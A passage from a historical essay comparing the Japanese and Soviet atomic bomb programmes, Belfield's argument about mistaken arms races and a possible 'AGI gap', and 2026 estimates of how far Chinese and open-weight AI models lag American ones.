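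A unit called the Alsos Mission followed the invading armies through Europe and seized German physicists, papers and equipment. In November 1944 it found documents in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage. Houghton credits this success to Groves's centralised intelligence system. McDonnell disagrees, pointing out that the Americans became confident only once an invasion had given them access to the laboratories and their staff.

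Karlsch and Walker (2005), in *New light on Hitler's bomb*, presented evidence that German physicists built and tested a nuclear device during the war, but the claim is controversial. Yamazaki, Kaji and Ichikawa, in *Comparative History of Early Nuclear Projects in Japan, Germany, and Russia*, report that Japanese historians who discussed it thought the supposed use of nuclear fusion needed careful examination. Even if a test took place in March 1945, Germany had no plant that could have supplied fissile material for a series of bombs.

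### The Army's project in Tokyo

Japan's army and navy distrusted each other and worked on the bomb separately for most of the war. The army started first. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016), Tatsusaburo Suzuki reported to Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda in October 1940 that a bomb was possible but that finding uranium would be a crucial problem. In April 1941 the army gave the research to Yoshio Nishina, a physicist at the RIKEN institute in Tokyo, and the work became known as Ni-Go, from the first syllable of his name.

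Nishina was well qualified. He had studied under Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, and in 1937 he built the first cyclotron outside the United States. A cyclotron accelerates particles so that physicists can fire them at atomic nuclei. His laboratory had more than 100 researchers by 1941. They first concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but not with the technology they had.

They nevertheless tried to enrich uranium, and in March 1943 chose a method called thermal diffusion. This method feeds a gas made from uranium, uranium hexafluoride, into a tall, narrow column between a hot surface and a cold one. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 tend to collect near the hot surface and rise with the warm gas, while the heavier ones drift towards the cold surface and sink. The gas at the top becomes only very slightly richer in uranium-235, so a useful plant needs a great many columns and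 a lot of heat.

The Allies had abandoned this process in 1941, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, although Oak Ridge later used a version with liquid hexafluoride to feed its other plants. Nishina's team chose a single method, while Oak Ridge used several.

RIKEN built its separation tower in 1944 but had very little uranium hexafluoride gas to put in it. The gas is corrosive and hard to make, and discussion of it takes up much of the surviving record of the project's meetings in 1943 and 1944, which Rider, Hehl and Injerd (2017) translated in *The “Kuroda Papers”*. By the spring of 1944 the team had too little gas to make progress, and uranium had corroded inside the copper tube. In February 1945 the researchers got a small sample out of the separator, but tests with the cyclotron indicated that it was not uranium-235.

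Masao Yamasaki, a RIKEN physicist, was responsible for checking whether the tower was working. Mizukawa's *Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, evidence of victims remains* reports, from Yamasaki's diary, that enrichment never succeeded. A note dated 10 May 1945 records that the last batch had also failed. The bomb itself existed only on paper. Physics Today's *Atomic plans return to Japan* describes a 23-page document, written by an officer who had interviewed Nishina, with diagrams of a weak atomic bomb.

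Fire then destroyed the separator. The better evidence points to an air raid in April 1945, though some accounts blame the firebombing of Tokyo on 10 March. Mizukawa and RIKEN's *A Century of Discovery* (2019) both give April, although the latter is an institutional history that includes some hearsay, by its own account. According to Ryohei Nakane, who had been enriching uranium at RIKEN, only charred wood and broken glass remained of his laboratory by the morning of 13 April (The Japan Times, 2003). Nishina gave up the project in June.

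### The Navy's committee and the Kyoto project

The Japanese navy began by asking whether a bomb was worth attempting. Captain Yoji Ito, of its technical research institute, organised a committee of physicists, chaired by Nishina, that met ten times between July 1942 and March 1943. The members thought that the United States was probably working on a bomb, that neither it nor Germany could finish one during the war, and that Japan would need ten years. The committee then disbanded, and Ito turned to radar.

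Yamazaki and colleagues found naval minutes suggesting that strong opposition from Hantaro Nagaoka, an eminent older physicist and the first head of physics at RIKEN, influenced this verdict. Even if he did influence it, the committee's estimate for Japan was fair. Its estimate for the United States was wrong, since the Trinity test came 28 months after the committee's last meeting.

A different part of the navy went ahead anyway. In 1942 it approached Bunsaku Arakatsu, a physicist at Kyoto Imperial University who had studied under Albert Einstein in Berlin. Arakatsu doubted that a bomb could be ready in time for the war, and the navy replied that the bomb could be used in the next one, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. His project, called F-Go after "fission", started with less than $80,000, an amount the Manhattan Project was spending about every half-hour in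 August 1944.

Shimizu (1982), in *Historical Sketch of the Scientific Field Survey in Hiroshima*, describes the Kyoto laboratory, where he was a lecturer. Within ten months of hearing about fission, the group had measured an average of 2.6 neutrons released per fission, close to the modern figure of about 2.4. But the military called up two of its active members, leaving Arakatsu with two staff, a few graduate students and some undergraduates who came temporarily. A wider committee of professors had what Shimizu calls a "very meager budget and materials". One professor managed to make pure uranium powder, and another tried to calculate whether a chain reaction was possible.

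Arakatsu chose to enrich uranium with a centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. His team designed one to turn 60,000 times a minute, held up and driven by magnets. They finished the basic design only a few months before Japan surrendered. Nobody built it, because by then air raids had wrecked nearly all the country's industry.

### The search for uranium

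Japan's army and navy looked for uranium ore at home and in Korea, China, Mongolia and Burma, but found little of use. Japan obtained only about 500 kilograms of uranium during the whole war, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *A closer look at the history of the atomic bomb* (2007). This contained roughly 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235.

In the spring of 1945 Germany sent a submarine, U-234, to Japan with 560 kilograms of uranium oxide, but its crew surrendered to American forces in the Atlantic after Germany's defeat. The cargo contained about 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235, a fifth of what one bomb required, according to History News Network's *Japan & Germany Wanted The Bomb, but Were Slow to Develop It*. Some writers doubt that the oxide was meant for a bomb and think Japan wanted it to make aviation fuel.

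Even if the submarine had arrived and Japan had extracted every atom of uranium-235 from both supplies, it would have had only about seven kilograms. Britain's MAUD group had optimistically thought in 1941 that ten would be enough for a bomb. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used several times as much.

### What Nishina wanted

The navy committee, which Nishina chaired, gave up in the same month that his own team chose an enrichment method for the army's project, Ni-Go. He probably saw no chance of Japan making a bomb before the war ended, and so seems to have had few qualms about the work. Ni-Go kept his young researchers out of the armed forces and brought money for his large cyclotron, which he had included in the project by suggesting that it would serve basic research on nuclear power.

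This explanation fits what Nishina did, but it is partly a reconstruction. In 1939 he had worried that the Americans might build a nuclear weapon and use it against Japan, and he himself told General Yasuda that a bomb might be possible. RIKEN's historians say that nobody will ever know what conflicts he felt. After the war he also had a reason to play down the cyclotron's military role, because he was trying to stop the Americans from destroying it. In November 1945 the Americans broke up both of RIKEN's cyclotrons and threw them into the sea.

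### The Hungnam story

There is a persistent story that Japan tested an atomic bomb at Hungnam, in what is now North Korea, days before it surrendered. The story began with a 1946 article in the *Atlanta Constitution*, based on the account of one Japanese officer identified by a false name. Robert Wilcox revived it in a 1980s book and dated the test to 12 August 1945.

Nobody has produced hard evidence of bomb research at Hungnam. The story sounds plausible because the town had large Japanese chemical works, including one that could make heavy water, and North Korea later mined uranium in the region. American officials sought comments in 1947 and 1948 from Japanese scientists who should have known of such a project. There is no sign that large numbers of scientists went to Korea and failed to return. According to History News Network, the historian Walter Grunden accepts that there may have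 been an explosion that day but does not think it was nuclear.

The shortage of fissile material is an even stronger objection. To test a bomb at Hungnam, Japan would have needed a hidden plant that could produce this material, something its leading nuclear laboratory had failed to do. The plant would also have needed uranium, which the army and navy had searched for across Asia without finding.

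### Why capable physicists were not enough

American investigators concluded after the war that Japan's nuclear physicists were as good as those of other countries. The Kyoto group included Hideki Yukawa, who in 1949 became the first Japanese physicist to win a Nobel Prize. *Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki, 2005) compares the two failed programmes by the scientists' performance and motives, and by their institutional support, which in Japan was much weaker than the science.

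The lack of uranium alone would have been enough to stop Japan. Even with a rich mine, Japan would have needed factories like those at Oak Ridge, and it was already struggling to supply its armed forces with conventional weapons. Robert Furman, who inspected Japan's nuclear work for the Manhattan Project after the surrender, said that if someone showed him a 40,000-foot warehouse he felt safe, because Oak Ridge was "a million feet". When Shimizu and his colleagues heard about Hiroshima, they could not at first believe that the weapon was atomic, because they knew how enormous an organisation it would have taken to separate the uranium.

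Japan wasted some of its limited resources through poor organisation. The army and navy divided a small number of specialists between rival projects and drafted others. They shared little information with Germany, while British and American scientists worked together. In *Secret Weapons and World War II* (2005), Grunden blames the failure of Japan's advanced weapons partly on the lack of effective central management, along with scarce resources and a weak industrial base. The book's description on Margins, a book site, calls that failure "nearly inevitable".

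Some Japanese officers also doubted that a bomb was worth pursuing. Nishina's military liaison, a major general, once asked him why they should not just use ten kilograms of ordinary explosive if a bomb needed ten kilograms of uranium. Better-informed officers had a stronger reason for doubt, because their own experts had told them that no country could finish a bomb in time, in which case Japan would lose nothing by spending its money on radar instead.

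Bombing mattered least, because the air raids ended the research without changing its result. They destroyed a separator that had already failed and factories that might have built a centrifuge, but too late for it to be of use.

Germany had a much stronger industry than Japan and, after conquering Belgium and Czechoslovakia, far more uranium. Its leaders' decision in 1942 not to start a crash programme therefore made more difference, although even a crash programme would probably have finished too late.

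### Belfield's argument about mistaken races

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, warned that the German case was one of two in which the United States rushed to build a new weapon while its rival did not. In his view, brilliant and well-meaning people believed each time that they were in a race for survival with a totalitarian state, and their work mainly brought a dangerous weapon into use sooner.

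Belfield doubts that the United States would have spent so much on the atomic bomb in peacetime. He thinks fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, and that the prospects for international control might have been much better if they had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death.

His second case is the missile gap, the false alarm that Lovely compared the commission's report to. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Gaither Report warned President Eisenhower that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961, with thousands to follow. A force that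 size might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, was working seventy-hour weeks on how to prevent such an attack. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to collect. In June 1961 a new secret estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at only four, all at one site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", but he had decided against a rapid build-up in 1958. Belfield estimates that the American response brought the build-up of such missiles forward by about five years.

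Belfield also mentions an earlier "bomber gap". American intelligence in the mid-1950s predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 of the feared model in 1956 and built only 93 in total. The Soviets made the same kind of mistake in the 1970s, when they assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty banning biological weapons. The Americans had given up their programme, and the Soviets went on to run the largest one in history.

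Belfield worries that AI researchers will one day see an "AGI gap", most likely with China, and support an American sprint. His main advice is to find out first whether the other side is racing. He also tells experts to be wary when officials emphasise secrecy, and not to give up their influence too easily. Ellsberg's experience supports the advice about secrecy, because outsiders could not check the classified estimates that alarmed him.

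### How well the argument holds

The Americans of 1941 could not have followed Belfield's main advice. In October 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as he could. Germany decided against an industrial programme eight months later, so there was not yet a decision to discover. By the time Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants in December 1942, Germany had made that decision, but no American knew of it. Wasting money on an unnecessary bomb programme looked like a much less serious mistake than letting Hitler have the only atomic bombs.

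Belfield would reply that the money spent was the least of the harm, because the project also brought forward a nuclear arms race. Few people in 1941 could have taken that into account. But many people who propose a sprint to AGI, including Aschenbrenner, already describe the technology as extremely dangerous, so they have to include that danger when they weigh the consequences of being wrong about China.

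The end of the German threat did not stop the work, which is another reason to doubt how much better intelligence would have helped. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb project, but almost everyone else stayed. McDonnell notes that Washington kept building at the same pace, though now because it feared the Soviet Union rather than Germany. He finds that intelligence and policy were also loosely connected in the 1960s, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara limited the growth of the American arsenal despite intelligence predictions that the Soviets were catching up.

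Information about a rival is most useful before a programme has its factories, staff and political backers. If the United States had learned in 1942 that Germany had given up on a bomb, it might not have built the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which were already running by late 1944. The companies building today's AI data centres have customers and investors as well as rivals, so evidence that China was not racing would give them little reason to stop.

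Belfield's estimate of a ten-year delay is the weakest part of his argument. Physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939, and Britain concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet Union built one by 1949, sooner than most American forecasters expected, and expanded its missile force in the 1960s. American planners misjudged which country would build the bomb and when the missiles would come, but they were right to think that a hostile power could acquire both.

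That does not fully answer Belfield, because the American project helped the Soviet one. Soviet spies stole designs from it, and the explosions over Japan proved that a bomb would work. The Japanese navy's experts had suspected an American programme but saw no reason to hurry because they thought nobody could build a bomb in time for the war, and after Hiroshima no government could believe that. China would likewise learn from a successful American sprint for AGI that the goal was reachable, even if it had not been racing until then.

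## How the Soviet Union caught up in four years

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the Trinity test. A lead of this kind has two parts:

lead = delay in starting at full scale + difference in building time

The delay is how much later the rival begins its full-scale programme. The difference in building time is how much longer the rival takes to finish than the leader did, and it is negative if the rival works faster. The leader has little control over the delay, because it ends when the rival decides to start.

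### The wartime laboratory

Soviet physicists were well placed to work on a bomb. According to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated around the time Germany invaded in June 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile uranium. Britain's MAUD group reached roughly the same figure that summer. Both calculations drew on an article that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Birmingham, had published openly. Materials were harder to get. Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, sent young colleagues to buy uranium nitrate from Leningrad's photographic shops, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*.

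The invasion stopped nearly all of this research. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the air force, then noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission. He guessed that other countries were secretly working on a bomb, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), the letter was not decisive because Soviet spies had already sent many reports of the same thing.

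One of those reports was the MAUD study, which a Soviet agent in London obtained. It reached Moscow in October 1941, the same month Roosevelt acted on its findings, but the Soviet government did nothing. The government could hardly have acted on the report while German armies were approaching the city, and it did not trust the evidence. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the report, perhaps to lure the Soviet Union into wasting resources on a weapon that would never work.

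Stalin ordered a small research effort on 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. Early in 1943 Kurchatov took charge of Laboratory No. 2, a new institute in Moscow. He doubted that a bomb could be ready in time for the war and would have preferred to keep working on protecting ships from mines. In April 1944 his laboratory had 74 employees, including 25 scientists. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project employed about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945, making it no bigger than the German one. In May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only another 400 people for the laboratory.

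### Beria's crash programme

Stalin made the atomic bomb a priority after Hiroshima. He had known about the Manhattan Project for years, and his spies had told him to expect a test in July, but Holloway thinks the bomb's use and the destruction it caused surprised him. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed a decree creating a Special Committee under Beria. The committee could give orders to any ministry, and a new directorate under it managed the mines and plants. The decree's most sensitive words were handwritten, which Shamberg takes as a sign that Soviet leaders did not trust their typists. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense, even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

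The programme's most urgent problem was uranium. The Manhattan Project had ore from the Belgian Congo, but in August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where theirs would come from. They had opened a mine at Taboshar, in Tajikistan, during the war, but its target was only four tons of uranium salts a year. Groves was also trying to keep uranium from them. According to the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an agency Groves ran controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany they were about to hand over to the Soviets, and American bombers destroyed a plant near Berlin that had made uranium metal.

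Soon after Germany's surrender, Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide that Groves had not secured, hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Kurchatov later said the find saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. Nikolaus Riehl, a German expert on making uranium metal, went to the Soviet Union and became a key figure at a plant that supplied the reactors. In 1946 prospectors found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. Most of the early programme's uranium came from Eastern Europe.

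The American uranium monopoly failed because it covered only known deposits. Before the war, uranium had few uses besides making a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. When governments had a reason to search, they found that it was reasonably plentiful, though most people had thought it was rare.

Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people in the Soviet programme, nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, including some 200,000 in Eastern Europe. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated in 1950 that the programme employed up to 460,000, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Many of the workers were prisoners. They dug uranium in Central Asia and put up the building for the plutonium reactor, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. The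 authorities released very few of these miners, even after their sentences ended.

Kurchatov's first reactor, an experimental one, started in Moscow on 25 December 1946. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow the neutrons down, and he chose graphite because the country had only two or three kilograms of heavy water. The reactor that made plutonium for the bomb started in June 1948 near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals. Its operators soon ran into problems and had to shut it down. Holloway recalls that the shutdown lasted a year, but that is hard to fit into the 14 months between the reactor's start and the bomb test.

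Khariton ran the weapons laboratory, which opened in April 1946 in the small town of Sarov, east of Moscow. The physicists had been working on their own design, but they had also received stolen plans of the American plutonium bomb. Peter Kapitsa, the most eminent Soviet physicist, told Stalin that imitation was a mistake because "the American way is very long and expensive". He soon left the project. Khariton favored copying the American design because it had already worked and relations with the United States were getting worse. He gave these reasons at the age of 89 in an interview with Higgins, *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*.

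The bomb that exploded near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949 closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. It contained 6.5 kilograms of plutonium and was about as powerful as the American bombs of 1945. The Soviet physicists tested their own design in 1951. Khariton said it was much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful, so they had copied to save time, not because they couldn't design a bomb.

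The Soviet bomb came later than planned, although Americans thought the Soviets had been very quick. Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to explain that they would miss the date.

### Where the four years came from

The American programme began at full scale in August 1942, when the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, and the Soviet one began three years later, in August 1945. The Americans then took 35 months to reach a test, and the Soviets took 48. The three-year delay and the 13 extra months account for the American lead of just over four years.

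| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale programme begins | August 1942 | August 1945 | 3 years |
| First reactor starts | December 1942 | December 1946 | Just over 4 years |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | Just over 4 years |

The Soviet programme took a year longer than the American one, and the delay came before its first reactor started. Both countries then took about 32 months to get from a working reactor to a bomb test. The most likely reason for the delay is a shortage of uranium, because Kurchatov had been designing a reactor since 1943 but did not have enough uranium to fill one. The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviets, because the Americans had already done a good deal of work on their reactor when the Army took over.

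The split also depends on which date counts as the American start. The New York Review of Books puts both programmes at about four years, and Gordin puts the American one at three and a half. If the American programme began with Roosevelt's go-ahead to Bush in October 1941, the delay grows to almost four years and the difference in building time shrinks to three months. If it began in December 1942, when Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants, the delay is two years and eight months and the difference is about a year and a half. The delay is the larger part of the lead in every case.

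Most of the American lead therefore came from a Soviet decision to wait. Stalin had good reasons to wait, because the German army was deep inside his country and there was no proof that a bomb would work. The United States removed both reasons in 1945, when it helped defeat Germany and then showed that the bomb worked by using it. A country cannot count on a similar delay if its rival already believes in the technology and has the resources to pursue it.

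The difference in wealth between the two countries mattered little once Stalin had made the bomb his first priority. The Soviet Union was in ruins and had a much smaller industrial base, but it took only about a year longer to build a bomb than the United States, the richest country in the world. But Gordin also points out that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. Followers still have to build the plants, even though they know that the goal is possible and can avoid some of the leader's mistakes.

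### What the spies supplied

At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain and came to the laboratory in 1944. Theodore Hall, another physicist, was 19 when he decided to pass on secrets. The third was David Greenglass. Historians did not identify the fourth, an engineer named Oscar Seborer with the Soviet codename "Godsend", until 70 years later (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security officers tapped telephones and read letters at Los Alamos but never caught a spy there.

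Fuchs's most useful information concerned plutonium, which Soviet physicists could not study because they had none. He told them that it undergoes spontaneous fission, in which some atoms split without being hit by a neutron. The neutrons this releases would set off a plutonium bomb too early if its parts came together as slowly as they do in a gun design. Los Alamos had to reorganise its work when it discovered this in 1944, whereas Kurchatov learned of it before he had a reactor. In June 1945 Fuchs also supplied a detailed description of the implosion bomb, and the material that reached Khariton included a cross-section.

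Even with the stolen papers, Soviet scientists had a lot of work to do. Khariton had sketches of the bomb but not all of the calculations behind them, so his team redid the calculations, partly to check that the Americans had not planted false information. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the spies, so he fed them ideas at seminars and suggested lines of research, which gave him a reputation for brilliant intuition.

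Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union range from one to three years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Khariton told Higgins that intelligence had saved two or three years. Holloway's book concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, according to Carnegie Quarterly, which is consistent with Khariton's estimate.

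Khariton's figure deserves some weight because he had no wish to flatter the spies. He gave the interview partly out of anger at former KGB officers who were claiming credit for Soviet weapons. *The Khariton version*, which he wrote with Smirnov, rejects the idea that intelligence officers rather than physicists were responsible for the first bomb. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, a senior official of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service admits that Soviet scientists used stolen information but says that the physicists did most of the work.

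Wellerstein doubts that anyone can quantify the time that spying saved, because the Soviets repeated the work. He also points out that the spies supplied only some information about making fissile material, which is most of the work of building a bomb, and that Soviet engineers had to figure out most of it themselves.

His second point is a reason to think the bomb drawings saved less time than Khariton believed. The drawings could bring the test forward only if Khariton's team would otherwise have finished its design after the plutonium was ready. Los Alamos developed its bombs in about 28 months. At that pace, Khariton's team at Sarov, which started in April 1946, would have had its own design by August 1948, a year before the test. The team might well have been slower than Los Alamos. Its own design was not ready to test until 1951, but that was a better bomb than the copy, which the team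 had worked on first.

The earlier intelligence may have been as useful as the drawings. Kurchatov became convinced from it in 1942 that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. He wrote at the time that the stolen material let his scientists skip many laborious stages of research. It helped them build the plants as well as the bomb, because he could choose a method of making fissile material with some confidence that it would work.

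### Uranium, forced labour and the open secret

The German uranium oxide may have mattered about as much as Fuchs did. If Kurchatov was right that it saved a year on the first reactor, then without it the Soviet Union would probably not have had enough plutonium for a test until 1950, however good its bomb drawings were. It would be wrong to add this year to the two or three that Khariton credited to espionage, because a programme finishes only when its slowest part does, and saving time on the other parts doesn't make it finish sooner.

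The supply of fissile material also determined which bomb the Soviets built. They had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if they had produced it earlier, their first bomb would have been the simpler gun type, and they would have needed Fuchs's information about implosion much less.

Nobody seems to have estimated how much time forced labour saved. It mainly let Stalin expand the mines and plants faster than the Soviet economy could otherwise have supported. He also took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe and could ignore the needs of a poor and exhausted population. A richer country could have hired the miners and builders instead, as the United States did at Hanford and Oak Ridge.

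The most valuable information was that a bomb would work. After the war, many American scientists argued that this had been the only real secret and that Hiroshima had given it away. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, physicists such as Oppenheimer and Szilard knew that any government with enough determination and resources could eventually build a bomb. Wellerstein explains that Groves and other well-informed generals did not expect to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union for ever, but still wanted secrecy to force it to rediscover thousands of industrial tricks, which would take money and time.

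Each side had a good argument about a different part of the lead. Hiroshima ended the Soviet delay, and secrecy at Los Alamos could not have prevented that. Secrecy could only lengthen the time the Soviets needed to build a bomb. The US government weakened even this effect in August 1945 when it published the Smyth Report, its own account of the Manhattan Project. Soviet scientists used the report, along with the stolen papers, to choose between methods.

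### What the Americans expected

In the late 1940s, American officials tried to predict how long their atomic monopoly would last. Gordin collected their forecasts, and the table gives the main ones.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time until a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | About 10 years |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years |
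| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least 4 years, and possibly more than 20 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably until mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest |

Nearly everyone expected the first Soviet atomic test to come later than it did. Senator Arthur Vandenberg was an exception in December 1945, when he suggested the Soviets would need two years, but within six months he had changed this to five. The CIA made its forecast 11 months before the test, and even the earliest date it gave was too late. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and admitted in 1954 that this had been a bad guess.

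People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew about every part of the Manhattan Project and gave the longest estimates. He knew how hard it had been to build the plants, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. He also knew that he controlled nearly all the world's known uranium, a secret most other forecasters didn't know. This made him too confident, because the Soviets' progress depended on how much uranium they could find. He knew more than anyone else about Soviet spying, yet Gordin thinks Groves left it out of his estimates.

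Groves was right about the obstacles. The shortage of uranium and the damage to industry slowed the Soviets more than the physics did, but he misjudged what Stalin would do to overcome them. His lower estimate in October 1945, five years for a country that made an all-out effort, was off by only about a year. The Soviet crash programme had already begun by then, so only the building time remained, but American intelligence had no agents in the Soviet Union who could have reported this.

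Bethe and Seitz came closer, but Gordin finds their reasoning less impressive than their result. Physicists knew that their Soviet colleagues were good and tended to think of the bomb as mainly a physics problem. Gordin suggests that their estimates held up because terror could speed up everything except the physics. This is hard to reconcile with his view that physics was not what held the Soviets back. It seems more likely that the physicists underestimated both the industrial work and Stalin's ability to force it through, and that these two errors cancelled out.

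The Air Force and Navy also had reasons to prefer particular forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, and each could find evidence for its view. The Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, expected a Soviet one soon. The Navy, which may have feared that the new weapon would make it obsolete, expected a longer wait.

Gordin points out that the forecasters meant different things by having a bomb. They might have meant knowing how to make one, running a reactor, producing plutonium, testing a device, or owning a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it. The Soviet Union reached these stages years apart. It had a detailed description of a working bomb in June 1945, a reactor in December 1946 and a successful test in August 1949. Khariton suggested that a shortage of plutonium then left it with no bombs until 1951. In November 1947, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav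 Molotov, said the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". He was right that the Soviet Union knew how to make one, but its first test was still 21 months away.

Vague definitions made the forecasts look more reliable than they were. Many people said "five years", which sounded like agreement, but they had different reasons and often meant different events. They said it in 1945 and were still saying it in 1947 and 1948, so the predicted date kept moving later. Gordin sees the same problem in predictions of AGI.

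The CIA stated clearly that it was predicting the date of the first Soviet test, but its forecast was still wrong. It gave mid-1953 as the probable date, which implied that the Soviets would need almost eight years from Hiroshima to do what the Manhattan Project had done in three.

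## How long leads in AI last and how they are lost

AI researchers can measure a lag directly because outsiders can test most leading models after release, whereas American forecasters in the 1940s had to guess how far behind the Soviet Union was. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models between four and eight months behind the best American ones.

### Measuring a lag

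The usual method takes a follower's model and looks back for the first leading model that scored at least as well on the same test:

lag = follower's release date − date a leading model first reached that score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, or standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps its parameters private, had moved on to 60.

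A lag calculated this way tells a government how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A government planning around its lead also wants to know when the follower will reach the leader's present position, and past lags are a poor guide to that because some advances are much harder to match than others. Epoch AI found that no Chinese model beat GPT-4 on its index for 14 months. But the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering.)

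Release dates can also understate a lead. If an American company used a model internally for three months before selling it, and a Chinese rival released its own model at once, a public lag of four months would be a real lag of seven. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Chinese developers may do the same, which would shorten the real lag. Outsiders cannot correct for either delay.

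### What the newest tests found

Two government bodies also test models for this purpose. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The table shows their results alongside Epoch AI's, including two recent ones from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

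| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, many subjects | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many subjects | 4 on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
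| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is low partly because it used a generous test of whether an open-weight model had caught up with a closed one. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Because these scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 per cent of those samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag was six months.

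The same data support a third answer. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 index points between January and May 2026. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to a lag of about seven months, close to CAISI's estimate.

CAISI treated models like pupils and test problems like exam questions. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a problem depends only on the model's ability and the problem's difficulty:

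chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

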